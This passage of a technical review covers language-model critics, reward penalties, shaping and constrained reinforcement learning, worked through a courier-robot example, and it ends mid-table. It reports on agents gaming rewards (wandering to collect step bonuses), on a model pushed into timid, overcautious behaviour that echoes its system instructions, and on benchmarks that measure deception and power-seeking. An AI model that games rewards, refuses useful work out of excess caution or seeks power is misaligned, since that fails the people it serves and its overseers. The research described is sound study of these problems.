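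To test whether the placement of rewards mattered, the researchers gave the critic's rewards to randomly chosen tokens, about as many as the real critic would have marked. The toxicity results were then no better than with PPO alone. This is good evidence that the benefit came from marking the right words, and that more frequent rewards alone were not enough. In the same task, training on the critic's rewards alone beat training on the task reward alone, which suggests that a toxicity score for a whole passage gave a rather poor training signal.

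### Which robot was at fault

With several agents, the program has to attach the penalty to the right agent as well as the right step. If two couriers have to lift a heavy planter together and one never turns up, the task reward is zero for both. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, explains that credit for a single language model has to be traced from the whole attempt to individual steps and tokens. In a team of language models, credit also has to be traced to the right agent, and it may belong to a role, a message, or a coordinating model's decision to create another agent. The survey finds few methods that assign credit to messages or to the coordinator.

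Nagpal and colleagues trained teams of simulated robots whose policies were small neural networks. Their method, LLM-MCA, gives a language model critic a prompt in four parts: the rules and goal of the environment, a description of the data, definitions of typical teamwork failures, and the required output. The failures are under-collaboration, in which too few agents attempt a job, and over-collaboration, in which too many do. The critic then reads the observations, actions and shared rewards, usually for a whole batch of attempts at once. It returns a number for each agent at each time step, with an explanation, but training uses only the numbers.

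In LLM-MCA, the critic's numbers completely replace the shared reward. The critic receives the shared reward as input and can take it into account, but if it penalises the wrong robot, no separate reward term corrects the mistake. LLM-MCA therefore depends more on its critic than RELC does, because RELC keeps the task reward in the sum.

The researchers noticed that the critic's scores often seemed to follow a plan for who should do what. An agent that departed from the plan lost credit sharply, which made training unstable. A per-step score may therefore penalise an approach that works as well as the critic's plan. To address the instability, the researchers built a second version, LLM-TACA, in which the critic also sends each agent its intended task as a short list of integers. The program gradually replaces these hints with zeros during training so that the trained agents can work without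 them. Both versions clearly outperformed established multi-agent methods on a foraging game, a simulated warehouse and a new task of assembling structures in space.

### Adding the marks to the advantage

CriticSearch puts its marks directly into the advantage. It converts Good to 1 and Bad to 0, and divides by the number of Good marks, so that the good searches in an attempt share one point between them. It then mixes this with the ordinary GRPO advantage of the whole attempt:

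$$\tilde A_t = \alpha A^{\text{turn}}_t + (1-\alpha)A^{\text{attempt}}$$

Of the three values tried for α, 0.25 worked best. In a successful attempt with an advantage of +1 and four searches, two of them marked Good, each Good search gets 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 = 0.875 and each Bad one gets 0.75. In a failed attempt with an advantage of −1, the Good searches get −0.625 and the Bad ones get −0.75. A Bad mark therefore withholds a bonus but subtracts nothing. A pointless search in a successful attempt still becomes more likely, but by slightly less than a useful one. With this formula, the courier's critic could slow the drift towards the flower bed but probably not reverse it.

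Small differences still accumulated during training. The critic raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average score on the four test sets from 31.0% to 34.3%, about the same gain as for the 7-billion-parameter model. Part of the gain came from more stable training. Without the critic, training collapsed after about 400 of the planned 800 steps, so the researchers reported results for the last version before the collapse.

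A critic with 30 billion parameters raised the smaller model's average further, to 36.5%. CriticSearch concludes that larger critics work better, but in its own results the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 37.7% with the larger critic, slightly less than with the small one. CriticSearch also compared several critics with human labels on 20 attempts. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the labels about 80% of the time. Plain GRPO judges every search by whether the final answer was right, and this method agreed with the labels least.

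*On Information Self-Locking* (March 2026) proposed AREW, a method that can make a step's advantage negative even in a successful attempt. AREW is meant for agents that have to ask questions, such as a diagnostic assistant. When trained only on the final result, these agents tended to ask uninformative questions and ignore the replies. Each habit makes the other harder to correct, because a good question brings no reward if the agent ignores the answer, and the agent can't learn to use answers if its questions bring in nothing new.

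AREW replaces the advantage A_t with A_t + λu_t, where

$$u_t = \begin{cases} +1/|P| & \text{if the critique approves step } t\\ -1/|N| & \text{if the critique faults step } t\\ 0 & \text{if it abstains}\end{cases}$$

|P| is the number of approved steps in the attempt and |N| the number of faulted ones. The u_t add up to zero, so the method moves credit between the steps of an attempt without changing the total.

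Suppose the courier makes a five-step crossing in which every step has an unpenalised advantage of +1.5. The critic faults step 3, where the courier drives onto the flowers, and approves the other four. With λ = 2, the advantage of step 3 drops to 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and that of each other step rises to 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. The sum is still 7.5, but the update now discourages driving onto the flowers and encourages the other steps. If the critic faults every step, AREW makes no correction, because the formula needs at least one faulted step and one approved step.

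Most of AREW's critiques do not come from a language model critic. In the medical task, a question gets +1 if the simulated patient's reply reveals new evidence. A second set of critiques is based on whether the agent's stated confidence in the correct diagnosis rose after the reply, which requires knowing the diagnosis. The results therefore support AREW's method of injecting criticism but provide little evidence about how well language models criticise.

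Using both kinds of critique raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 50.5% to 61.3% on medical diagnosis, from 21.3% to 42.3% on hard troubleshooting dialogues, and from 18.3% to 80.3% on one version of a task about guessing a user's preferences. AREW scored higher in all 28 comparisons across two models and seven tasks, though by only 0.4 points in one. On a customer-service test with a 14-billion-parameter model, average reward after 70 training steps was 0.50 instead of 0.20.

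The paper also derives how good the critiques have to be. To a first approximation, the improvement they add is proportional to

$$2\,\text{Acc} - 1$$

where Acc is the share of correct critiques, weighted by how much each one affects the update. Critiques that are right 75% of the time give half the benefit of perfect ones, and coin flips give none. The researchers tested this by reversing a random share of the critiques. On the hard troubleshooting task, the score fell from 36.0% with no reversals to 23.3% when they reversed half, close to the 21.3% without AREW. The preference task is harder to interpret. Its scores were 80.3%, 40.0%, 65.0%, 31.3%, 22.3% and 30.3% as the share of reversals rose from zero to one half in steps of ten points. Such jumps point to large differences between training runs. And with half the critiques reversed they carry no information, yet the score was still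 12 points above plain PPO. Some of the 62-point gain may therefore be luck, or an effect of the extra training term that has nothing to do with the critiques' content.

### Reading the penalty off the agent's own reaction

If the agent is a language model, the program can work without marks and severities. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) measures a criticism by how much it changes the agent's choice.

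The method, RICL, looks at each situation in a finished attempt. A second language model reads what happened from that point on and writes feedback for that situation. The program puts the feedback into the agent's prompt and asks for its action probabilities again. If π₀ is the policy without the feedback and π′ the policy with it, the estimated advantage of action a in situation s is

$$\hat A(s,a) = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)} + \log Z(s)\right)$$

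where β is a scaling factor and Z(s) is the same for every action in that situation. The method averages this estimate over several attempts.

Suppose a language model steers the courier, and at the edge of the bed it drives on with probability 0.8 and turns aside with probability 0.2. After it reads that it crushed the tulips last time, the probabilities become 0.3 and 0.7. The natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the old is −0.98 for driving on and +1.25 for turning aside, so nobody had to decide that the fault was worth 2 out of 3. The feedback would presumably change the probabilities little at steps 4 and 5, so they would receive little blame.

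A theorem in the paper states that for any two policies, there is some reward function whose advantages account for the difference between them. This justifies the formula but doesn't show that the feedback is right, because the theorem also covers changes caused by bad advice, where the matching reward function is one nobody wants. Experiments have to test whether the estimates are accurate.

The most direct experiment used a corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other, which was small enough that the true advantages could be computed exactly. RICL came close to them with about 10 sampled attempts. The standard Monte Carlo method, which averages the returns of many attempts, needed about 1,000 for similar accuracy. This task is close to ideal for a language model, which has already learned in training that doors need keys. RICL's gain over Monte Carlo might well be smaller in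 an environment with unfamiliar rules.

The same researchers then used these estimates to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on four tasks in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions. GPT-4o mini wrote the feedback. This training method, RICOL, reached about the same success rates as PPO in roughly a tenth of the environment steps PPO needed to train a language model of similar size, and a fiftieth of the steps it needed to train a small network. The trained model also outperformed GPT-4o mini acting as the agent, so it did more than copy its critic. A second stage of training switched to the real rewards, so the critic's feedback accounts for only part of the final success rates.

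Matching feedback to the specific situation seems to be important. Applying feedback to the attempt it came from gave 7.2% higher accuracy in choosing the expert's action than applying it to a different attempt. Training still worked with hand-written feedback that was correct only 70% of the time.

In its current form, RICL works only where the program can list every possible action, which it needs to do to compute Z(s).

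### Testing the critic's choice before paying for it

All the methods so far that use a language model critic trust its judgement about which step mattered. One way to check that judgement is to ask what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes a method called C3 that replaces one turn with a default action and takes the difference in reward as that turn's credit. According to the survey, if a model only estimates the alternative outcome, the credit is a proxy unless someone calibrates it by restoring the environment and running the alternative.

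PROVER, the method that Jung and colleagues published in September 2026, does restore the environment. It works on groups of eight attempts in which some succeeded but fewer than half. The critic compares a successful attempt with the failed ones and proposes a segment of up to four turns that may have made the difference. The program then returns the environment to the moment just before the segment and lets the current policy finish the task eight times. It does the same from the moment just after. The estimated value of the segment is

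$$\hat\Delta = \hat V_{\text{after}} - \hat V_{\text{before}}$$

where each V̂ is the share of the eight runs that succeed. If Δ̂ is positive, the program adds λΔ̂, with λ = 1, to the advantage of every token that the agent produced in the segment. Otherwise it adds nothing.

Suppose two of the eight original attempts succeeded, so the average is 0.25 and each successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75. If two of eight runs started before the segment succeed, and six of eight started after it do, Δ̂ is 0.5. The turns in the segment then get an advantage of 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25, and the rest of the attempt stays at 0.75. The critic only selects the segment, and the success rates of the runs determine the size of the bonus.

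Jung and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on household tasks in AlfWorld, online shopping in WebShop and question answering with a search engine (SearchQA). They also ran CriticSearch with the same critic model, GPT-5.4-mini. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Policy and method | AlfWorld | WebShop | SearchQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, GRPO | 84.1 | 42.5 | 35.6 | 54.1 |
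| 2 billion, CriticSearch | 85.1 | 39.2 | 38.5 | 54.3 |
| 2 billion, PROVER | 90.8 | 47.7 | 39.8 | 59.4 |
| 4 billion parameters, GRPO | 93.8 | 45.7 | 40.9 | 60.1 |
| 4 billion, PROVER with random segments | 94.0 | 42.4 | 42.8 | 59.7 |
| 4 billion, CriticSearch | 95.3 | 48.1 | 43.5 | 62.3 |
| 4 billion, PROVER | 98.3 | 47.9 | 47.0 | 64.4 |

PROVER's average is 5.4 points above GRPO's for the smaller model and 4.3 for the larger one. GRPO with a matching number of additional attempts did no better than ordinary GRPO, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gain. The critic's choice of segment also mattered. With randomly chosen segments, the average fell to GRPO's level. On SearchQA, 19.5% of the random segments showed a positive effect, compared with 62.5% of those the critic proposed.

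The table is also an independent test of CriticSearch. On search questions, it gained 2.9 and 2.6 points over GRPO, close to the gains its developers reported. Results on the other tasks were mixed, and the smaller model got worse at shopping. Direct marks from a critic seem to work for the kind of task they were designed for, but may not work for others.

A stronger critic did not give better results here either. The full GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.4-mini on all three tasks, and a local model with 9 billion parameters had the highest AlfWorld score. The differences are small, though, and the reported spread covers three evaluation runs, which may understate the variation between separate training runs.

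Testing with only eight runs from each point is also noisy. If the policy succeeds a quarter of the time from both points, a worthless segment will still show a positive Δ̂ in about 39% of tests. Since the program keeps positive results and ignores negative ones, it gives some bonuses to segments that scored well by chance. More runs would reduce this but take more computation. The method also needs an environment that the program can rewind, so it wouldn't work in a real garden.

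PROVER could not protect the flowers in the courier example, because it only adds bonuses and its test measures success at the task. If success means delivering the parcel, runs that start on the far side of the flower bed should succeed at least as often as runs that start at the edge. If a critic proposed step 3 as the decisive moment, PROVER would, if anything, give the robot a bonus for crossing.

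## How large should the penalty be, and can it change which behaviour is best?

With a critic that never makes mistakes, any deduction above 3 points puts the courier's long route ahead of the flower bed. Real critics make two kinds of error. Let d be the probability that the critic flags a trip across the flowers, and q the probability that it wrongly flags a trip round them. Each flag costs λ points (leaving severity aside), and the critic never flags a robot that stays put. The average returns are then

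$$\text{cross: } 5-\lambda d \qquad\quad \text{go round: } 2-\lambda q \qquad\quad \text{stay put: } 0$$

Going round beats crossing if λ(d − q) is more than 3, and it beats staying put if λq is less than 2. So the long route is the best choice only when

$$\frac{3}{d-q} \;<\; \lambda \;<\; \frac{2}{q}$$

With d = 0.9 and q = 0.1, any λ between 3.75 and 20 works. With d = 0.7 and q = 0.3, λ would have to be above 7.5 and below 6.67, so no value works.

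| λ | Cross / go round (d = 0.9, q = 0.1) | Best choice | Cross / go round (d = 0.7, q = 0.3) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 / 1.8 | Cross | 3.6 / 1.4 | Cross |
| 5 | 0.5 / 1.5 | Go round | 1.5 / 0.5 | Cross |
| 10 | −4 / 1 | Go round | −2 / −1 | Stay put |
| 25 | −17.5 / −0.5 | Stay put | −12.5 / −5.5 | Stay put |

With the less accurate critic, the robot switches straight from trampling to doing nothing when λ reaches about 7.1, and no value of λ makes the detour the best behaviour. Such a value exists only if q/d is below 2/5, where 2 and 5 are the unpenalised returns of the detour and of trampling. If the detour were shorter and earned 4 points, the owner could use a much less accurate critic, with q/d up to 4/5.

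The owner of the worse critic can ask it three times about each trip and deduct points only if it flags the trip at least twice. If the errors are independent, d rises to 0.78 and q falls to 0.22, and any λ from about 5.3 to 9.3 works. Independence is doubtful, though, when the same model reads the same recording three times. The owner could instead deduct 1 point for staying put, which raises the upper limit on λ from 6.67 to 10, so any λ between 7.5 and 10 works.

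### Shaping that cannot change the best policy

A plain penalty works by changing which behaviour earns most, and this is also how a faulty critic does harm. Potential-based reward shaping gives up that power in exchange for a guarantee. It starts with a potential Φ, which is a number for each situation that rates how promising the situation looks. For every move from situation s to situation s′, the program adds

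$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the task reward. Over an attempt of T steps, the discounted total of these additions is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] \;=\; \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each situation between the first and last is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so it cancels. If the final potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That amount depends only on where the attempt starts, so it cannot change the ranking of policies.

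Suppose the courier's critic gives a potential of −4 to any situation with crushed flowers and 0 to all others. With γ = 1, the trip across the bed looks like this:

| Step | Task reward | Potential before → after | Shaping | Plain penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 → 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 → 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (flowers) | −1 | 0 → −4 | −4 | −4 |
| 4 | −1 | −4 → −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (delivery) | 9 | −4 → 0 | +4 | 0 |
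| Total | 5 | | 0 | −4 |

The shaping subtracts 4 points when the robot drives onto the tulips and adds them back at the door. Crossing the tulips still has a return of 5 and remains the best policy. Leaving the final potential at −4 would stop the robot from regaining the points, but the shaping would then be an ordinary penalty, without the guarantee that it leaves the best policy unchanged.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved the guarantee in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of addition to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a worse policy score highest in some environment. Their theorem explained some well-known "bugs" in earlier shaping schemes, which had used other kinds of additions. *HarnessMDP* (2026) gives a version for undiscounted tasks of fixed length, which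 most closely matches the courier's plain sums.

Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, an agent that receives the shaping makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potential added to its action-value estimates. The critic's opinion therefore acts as a first guess, which the agent corrects as it learns from the task reward, so the courier would start with a bias against flower beds and lose it.

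Such shaping can speed up learning, but it can't change which behaviour is best, so it can't forbid trampling the flowers. A plain penalty can, though it can also mislead the agent. Shaping suits a task reward that is right but arrives rarely, as with a maths answer, because the critic's mistakes can't change the goal. If the task reward leaves out the flowers, the owner needs a plain penalty, since trampling would still be the best behaviour under shaping. Shaping also does nothing in plain GRPO when γ = 1, because all attempts in a group start from the same prompt and so receive the same total shaping reward.

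Rewards and penalties that language models write usually lack this form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its own generated rewards, some of which penalise an agent for making no progress, carry no guarantee. It warns especially about bonuses that repeat at every step, which can favour longer attempts. If the courier's critic gave 1.5 points for every step spent off the flowers, each step would earn a net 0.5, and the robot would earn the most by wandering along the paths for as long as the trip could last.

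### Language model scores as potentials

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) apply the theorem to a language model's judgement in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*. A language model splits a task into subgoals, such as fetching a key, and rates from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to completing the current one. The potential is this rating times a constant c. They conclude that the ratings can be wrong in any situation without changing which policies are best, and that bad ratings can at worst slow learning.

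They checked this on a problem with three situations and two actions, "forward" and "stay". They tried four potentials, including one with values 10 to 20 times the task reward. With each one, going forward twice remained the best of the four possible policies. Its value changed from 0.90 to between −5.05 and 1.40, depending on the potential, which the theorem allows.

The guarantee is narrower than the paper suggests, for two reasons. First, in the proof, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero because the attempt never ends, but attempts that do end need a final potential of zero. In the three-situation problem, a potential of −2 at the end and 0 elsewhere would make finishing worth −0.72, which is less than the −0.47 from moving back and forth forever. Second, the formula uses the same subgoal to rate the situations before and after a step. When the subgoal changes, the next step subtracts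 a rating for the new subgoal, so the terms no longer cancel and leave a bonus or penalty. Rating the situation after the step against the new subgoal would fix this.

The paper contains no evidence that the shaping speeds up learning, because its only training experiment set c = 0, which switches the shaping off. Rating every step with a 14-billion-parameter model on an ordinary processor would have taken weeks. The experiment instead compared plain PPO with an agent that received the language model's subgoals, on a small grid puzzle with a key and a door. PPO solved 28.1% of attempts, and the agent with subgoals solved 9.3%. Both trained for only 30,000 steps on a puzzle that usually takes about 500,000 to learn, and with three runs each the uncertainty ranges overlap. The agent never advanced past its first subgoal in any run, because the program that checked for completion looked for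 phrases like "pick up", while the model had written subgoals like "Turn left to face east again".

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, trained agents with this shaping switched on. A small vision language model, which reads images as well as text, compared pairs of pictures from simulated robot tasks and chose the one it judged closer to the goal. A second network learned a score from these choices, as a reward model does, and the program turned the score into a potential between 0 and 0.9, with 0 at the end of an attempt. The potential is kept below 1 because reaching the goal earns 1 point but gives up the potential the agent had just before. If that potential was 0.9, the last step still earns 0.1. If it was 1.5, the agent would lose 0.5 on its first success, which would discourage it from reaching the goal again,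 even though the best policy would be the same in theory. The small model's labels were less accurate than a large model's would have been, but they still sped up learning.

Müller and Kudenko kept retraining their potential as the agent explored, and they cite a proof that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes. *Length Value Model* (2026), which considers using a forecast of answer length to shape a language model's training, cautions that the standard guarantee assumes a fixed potential. The two positions are compatible because the potential can change without breaking the cancellation, provided the program subtracts exactly the number it added for the same situation one step earlier.

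### A limit on flags in place of a fixed weight

Many owners would find it easier to say how often they can accept trampling than how many points a tulip is worth. Constrained reinforcement learning lets them do that. The agent maximises its task return subject to a limit H on its average cost, which here is the number of flags per trip. The program still subtracts λ times the cost, but it now adjusts λ during training:

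$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(\hat J_C - H)\big)$$

Ĵ_C is the average cost measured in the latest round, and α sets how quickly λ changes. Used this way, λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. It rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent is within it.

With the better critic (d = 0.9, q = 0.1), a limit of 0.2 flags per trip, and α = 0.5, λ starts at 0 and the robot crosses, averaging 0.9 flags per trip. λ therefore grows by 0.35 a round and reaches 3.85 after 11 rounds. Going round is now best and the average drops to 0.1 flags per trip, so λ falls by 0.05 a round until it passes below 3.75 and crossing is best again. In the long run the robot meets the limit of 0.2 flags per trip exactly, but it still ruins the flowers because it crosses on one trip in eight.

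The right limit is 0.1, the critic's false alarm rate. A higher limit allows some trampling. With a lower limit, even a robot that always takes the detour exceeds it, so λ climbs past 20 and deliveries become rare. The owner therefore has to know the critic's error rate to set H, just as with a fixed λ. With the worse critic (d = 0.7, q = 0.3), no limit produces the detour. At H = 0.3, a robot that always takes the detour gets 0.3 flags per trip and averages 2 points. A robot that crosses on three trips in seven and stays at home on the other four gets the same number of flags but averages 2.14 points.

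The problem with averages is well known in this field. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that an agent can break a rule at particular steps while its total stays under the limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) adds that the multiplier method guarantees compliance only for an average over the policies seen in training, and that nobody can average the parameters of a large language model in that way. It proposes a fixed penalty only on the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the limit. For the courier with the better critic and H = 0.1, the detour would then incur no penalty, so any λ above 3.75 would work, however large. The worse critic would still fail, because the robot that alternates between crossing and staying at home would incur no penalty either.

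The multiplier can also fail to settle. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained simulated controllers this way, using a formal safety check instead of a language model to supply the penalty signal. On a pendulum, the best version saved during training broke the safety condition in 7.95% of cases, but the final versions broke it in 43.49% on average, with very large differences between runs. On a simulated quadrotor drone, the rate rose from 35.40% to 59.35%. The paper's main method overrides unsafe actions before they happen, which brings such violations to zero by construction. An owner who can't accept any trampling needs a block of that kind, because an agent trained with a penalty may still trample when the reward for doing so outweighs the penalty.

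In GRPO, normalisation can cancel out the size of a penalty. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot policies that take in images and instructions, avoids this by normalising the rewards and the costs separately before subtracting:

$$\hat A_i = \hat A^{\text{reward}}_i - \eta\,\hat A^{\text{cost}}_i$$

In a group with two crossings and two detours, where the critic flags only the crossings, both terms are +1 for a crossing and the result is 1 − η. Training therefore makes crossing less likely when the multiplier η exceeds 1, whatever the units of the reward, and a larger η strengthens this effect.

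### Written rules as constraints

These methods have traditionally used a hand-written cost function for each rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) let people write the rules in ordinary language. GPT-3.5 condensed each rule, and a small text encoder (a network that turns text into a list of numbers) compared the result with a description of what the agent was doing. If the two were similar enough, the program recorded a violation. The multiplier was then applied to these predicted violations, and the agent had no access to the true ones.

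The models are old, but the experiments show where such a system can fail. Agents had to collect objects in a grid with lava, water and grass, or steer a robot round hazards, under one of 20 rules per environment. The predictor caught 98.0% of violations, and 89.8% of its flags were correct. The first figure corresponds to d, but calculating q from the second requires knowing how common violations were. If half of the checked steps were violations, q would be about 11%, and if one in ten were, it would be about 1%. In a grid with a single safe path through lava, agents broke the rule 3.2 times per attempt, or 6.8 times when the researchers left out the step that shortens the rule. Asking GPT-3.5 whether a step broke the rule gave the worst results, and asking GPT-4 worked better, but not as well as the comparison of texts.

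In some tasks these agents broke fewer rules than agents trained on the true costs. Lou and colleagues suggest that the predictor flagged some risky but permitted actions, making the policy more cautious. False alarms can therefore add a safety margin if acceptable behaviour still earns enough reward to be worthwhile. In the courier example, the detour is no longer worth taking once λq reaches 2.

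Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to teams of agents in *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*. They found that relying on textual similarity alone could misjudge whether a rule had been broken, so they also asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whether each agent had broken it. The cost was the similarity score if the model answered "yes" and zero if it answered "no". Teams trained this way broke far fewer rules than teams trained with other methods, for comparable rewards. In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) proposed learning the rules from examples of good and bad behaviour, with a separate multiplier for each rule, but tested this only in a small text-based navigation task.

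A model's judgement can also be used directly in the update of the multiplier, λ. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, kept the simulator's collision costs and added a term for how closely camera images matched descriptions of danger, averaged over each round of training. The term had a negligible effect on λ. The difference in scale may be part of the reason, since the limit on collision costs was 25 per attempt and the image score lies between 0 and 1. Averaging also discards information about when the danger appeared, although on the race track they analysed, the scores did not rise before collisions. A separate bonus in the reward seemed to reduce the worst outcomes in heavy traffic, though perhaps partly because the cars drove less.

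### Penalties that were too strong

Penalties can also push a language model into overly safe behaviour, like the courier that stays at home. In *RLNVR*, a small preprint, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a model with half a billion parameters to write social media posts. A post typically received between 0.1 and 0.8 points, and more if it resembled posts that had done well. Fixed rules, rather than a language model critic, deducted points for copying the prompt, answers too similar to each other, repetition, suspicious patterns and empty answers. One creative post could trigger several deductions. The model retreated to "ultra-safe" behaviour, echoing the prompt and eventually its own system instructions. Krishnan and Evans cut the penalties by 60–75% and recommend keeping the largest possible total penalty below half of a typical positive reward.

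Their figures contradict each other, because they give −0.85 first as the harmful total and then as the total after the repair, down from −2.8. The listed penalties add up to between 0.85 and 1.0, which fits the first version, but a fall from 2.8 to 0.85 is a 70% cut, which fits the second. Neither version satisfies the recommended rule, which would allow a total penalty of at most 0.4 even for a post that earned 0.8. They also changed the wording of the instructions, so the smaller penalties may not explain all of the improvement. The account is a plausible example of stacked penalties making an agent timid, but it can't support a numerical rule.

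*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied one penalty and measured the effect. In its setup, a language model answers a science question, receives a remark that challenges, questions or supports its answer, and answers again. The remarks come from templates and don't reveal the solution, so the penalty depends on a check of both answers, not on the remark.

| First answer → second answer | Reward |
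|---|---|
| Wrong → right | +1.0 |
| Right → right | +0.6 |
| Right → wrong | −1.0 |
| Wrong → wrong | −0.1 |

Raising the last penalty from 0 to 0.1 increased the share of questions that the model corrected from 3.48% to 5.09%. At 0.4, corrections fell sharply and the model abandoned more right answers.

The reward table accounts for part of this. Let p be the chance that the first answer is right, c the chance that a new answer is right if the first was wrong, and w the penalty for staying wrong. Changing the answer has the higher expected reward when

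$$c\,(1-p)(1+w) > 1.6\,p$$

If the model guesses among the three remaining options of a multiple-choice question, c is 1/3. It should then change its answer if p is below 17% with no penalty, below 19% with w = 0.1, and below 23% with w = 0.4. So a stronger penalty makes it worth giving up answers that are more likely to be right. This is consistent with the model losing more correct answers, but it doesn't explain why corrections fell. Xu and colleagues attribute that fall to a general tendency to overreact.

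The size of the penalties mattered less than which outcomes the reward distinguished. With a 9-billion-parameter model, rewarding only the correctness of the second answer left accuracy after the remark at 45.0%, about the same as without training. Distinguishing the four outcomes raised accuracy to 50.1%, and tuning their weights added only 1.1 points.

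## Do agents in games, driving and control behave better with a critic in the loop?

### Text adventures with an artificial conscience

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) was an early large test of such penalties. It used 25 text adventures that Infocom published in the 1980s, in which the player types commands such as "open door" and earns points for solving puzzles. The games often reward bad behaviour. When human experts played them through, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

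Student annotators spent six months reading the games' source code and marking every event in which the player harms someone. They rated each event's severity from 1, for acts like trespassing, to 3, for killing. The immorality score is the sum of these severities over one attempt at a game.

GPT-2 proposed commands for the agent, and a small network learned the action value of each one from the game's points. The critic was RoBERTa-large, a language model fine-tuned on everyday moral judgements. It received each command as a sentence beginning with "I" and scored how wrong the action was, with no explanation. If the score passed a threshold, the program subtracted either 0.5 from the reward or 10 from the command's action value. The researchers also tested both penalties with an "oracle" that used the students' marks instead of RoBERTa's scores.

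| Penalty | Source of the verdict | Immorality per attempt | Share of the game completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| 0.5 off the reward | Classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| 10 off the action value | Classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| 10 × the raw score off the action value | Classifier, no threshold | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| 0.5 off the reward | Oracle | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| 10 off the action value | Oracle | 0.13 | 3.52% |

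With the classifier and a threshold, immorality fell by 31% or 39%, and the agents got about as far in the games as before. The paper's text gives the larger reduction as 64% and the number of games that improved as 23 of 25, but its tables show 39% and 22 games. Two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for about half of the total reduction, so a typical game improved less than the average.

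The classifier was mediocre at telling immoral commands from harmless ones. Given one of each, it scored the immoral one higher 72.5% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold so that it flagged 10% of harmless commands. When they instead deducted points for every command in proportion to its score, the agents behaved worse and made less progress, which the researchers attribute to noise in the scores. They also tried a second classifier, which rated how pleasant a situation was and recognised immoral commands less reliably. With the same deduction of 10, it reduced immorality only to 2.44.

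The two penalties differed in size, so the comparison doesn't establish that a penalty works better on the action value than on the reward. Deducting 10 from the action value effectively bans a command, so the oracle agent committed only the immoral acts it couldn't avoid. Deducting 0.5 from the reward may leave a theft profitable even when the classifier judges it correctly. The action-value penalty also requires the classifier to keep screening commands during play, so the table shows how well the agent behaved with the classifier still running. An advantage of this screening is that it works from the first step of training, before the agent has learned anything from its own immoral acts.

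Hendrycks and colleagues point out that one advantage of the reward penalty is that it can take an action's consequences into account. The program applies the penalty after the action, when the game has already described what happened. Their classifier read only the command, so it did not use that description.

All of these agents played poorly. Human experts finished the games with an immorality score of 14.12, or 0.14 per percentage point of progress, compared with 0.52 for the best agent with a classifier. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty can remove a lot of pointless harm. It provides less evidence about harm that helps the player win, since the agents rarely got that far.

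A much smaller experiment is the closest match to the example of the courier and the flower bed. In *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent*, Wang (2024) put a vase on the shortest path through a 10-by-10 grid. GPT-3.5 rated breaking a vase −3 on a scale from −10 to 10, and the program added this rating to the reward. Once trained, the agent never hit the vase, while an agent trained without the ratings hit it 215 times in 300 test attempts. The penalty was not the only influence, because the program also made the agent avoid a step onto the vase 30% of the time.

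Wang's second grid shows a problem with adding up penalties. One route killed a person and the other broke ten vases. GPT-3.5 rated killing a person −10, the bottom of the scale, but the penalties for ten vases added up to −30, so the fatal route scored higher. When Wang asked the model to compare the two outcomes as wholes, it rated breaking the vases as better. The program then slightly raised the action values along the routes rated better, and the agent eventually stopped choosing the fatal one.

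### A penalty in training against prompting and steering

Prompting a language model to play, or steering an agent after training, may take fewer resources than training with a penalty. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares these options on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games in which the player picks from a list of choices. The games come with labels for harms such as deception and killing, and for choices that gain power.

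On ten of the games, the researchers trained one agent for points alone. They trained another with a deduction from the action value of any choice that a classifier flagged as immoral, harmful to others' wellbeing or power-seeking. They also steered the first agent after training, by mixing its action probabilities with those of a classifier that avoids one type of harm:

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{classifier}}(a)$$

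Finally, they prompted Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model from 2023, to play the games, with and without an instruction to behave ethically. The table shows violations and power-seeking relative to an agent that chooses at random, which scores 100.

| Agent | Points, % of those available | Violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
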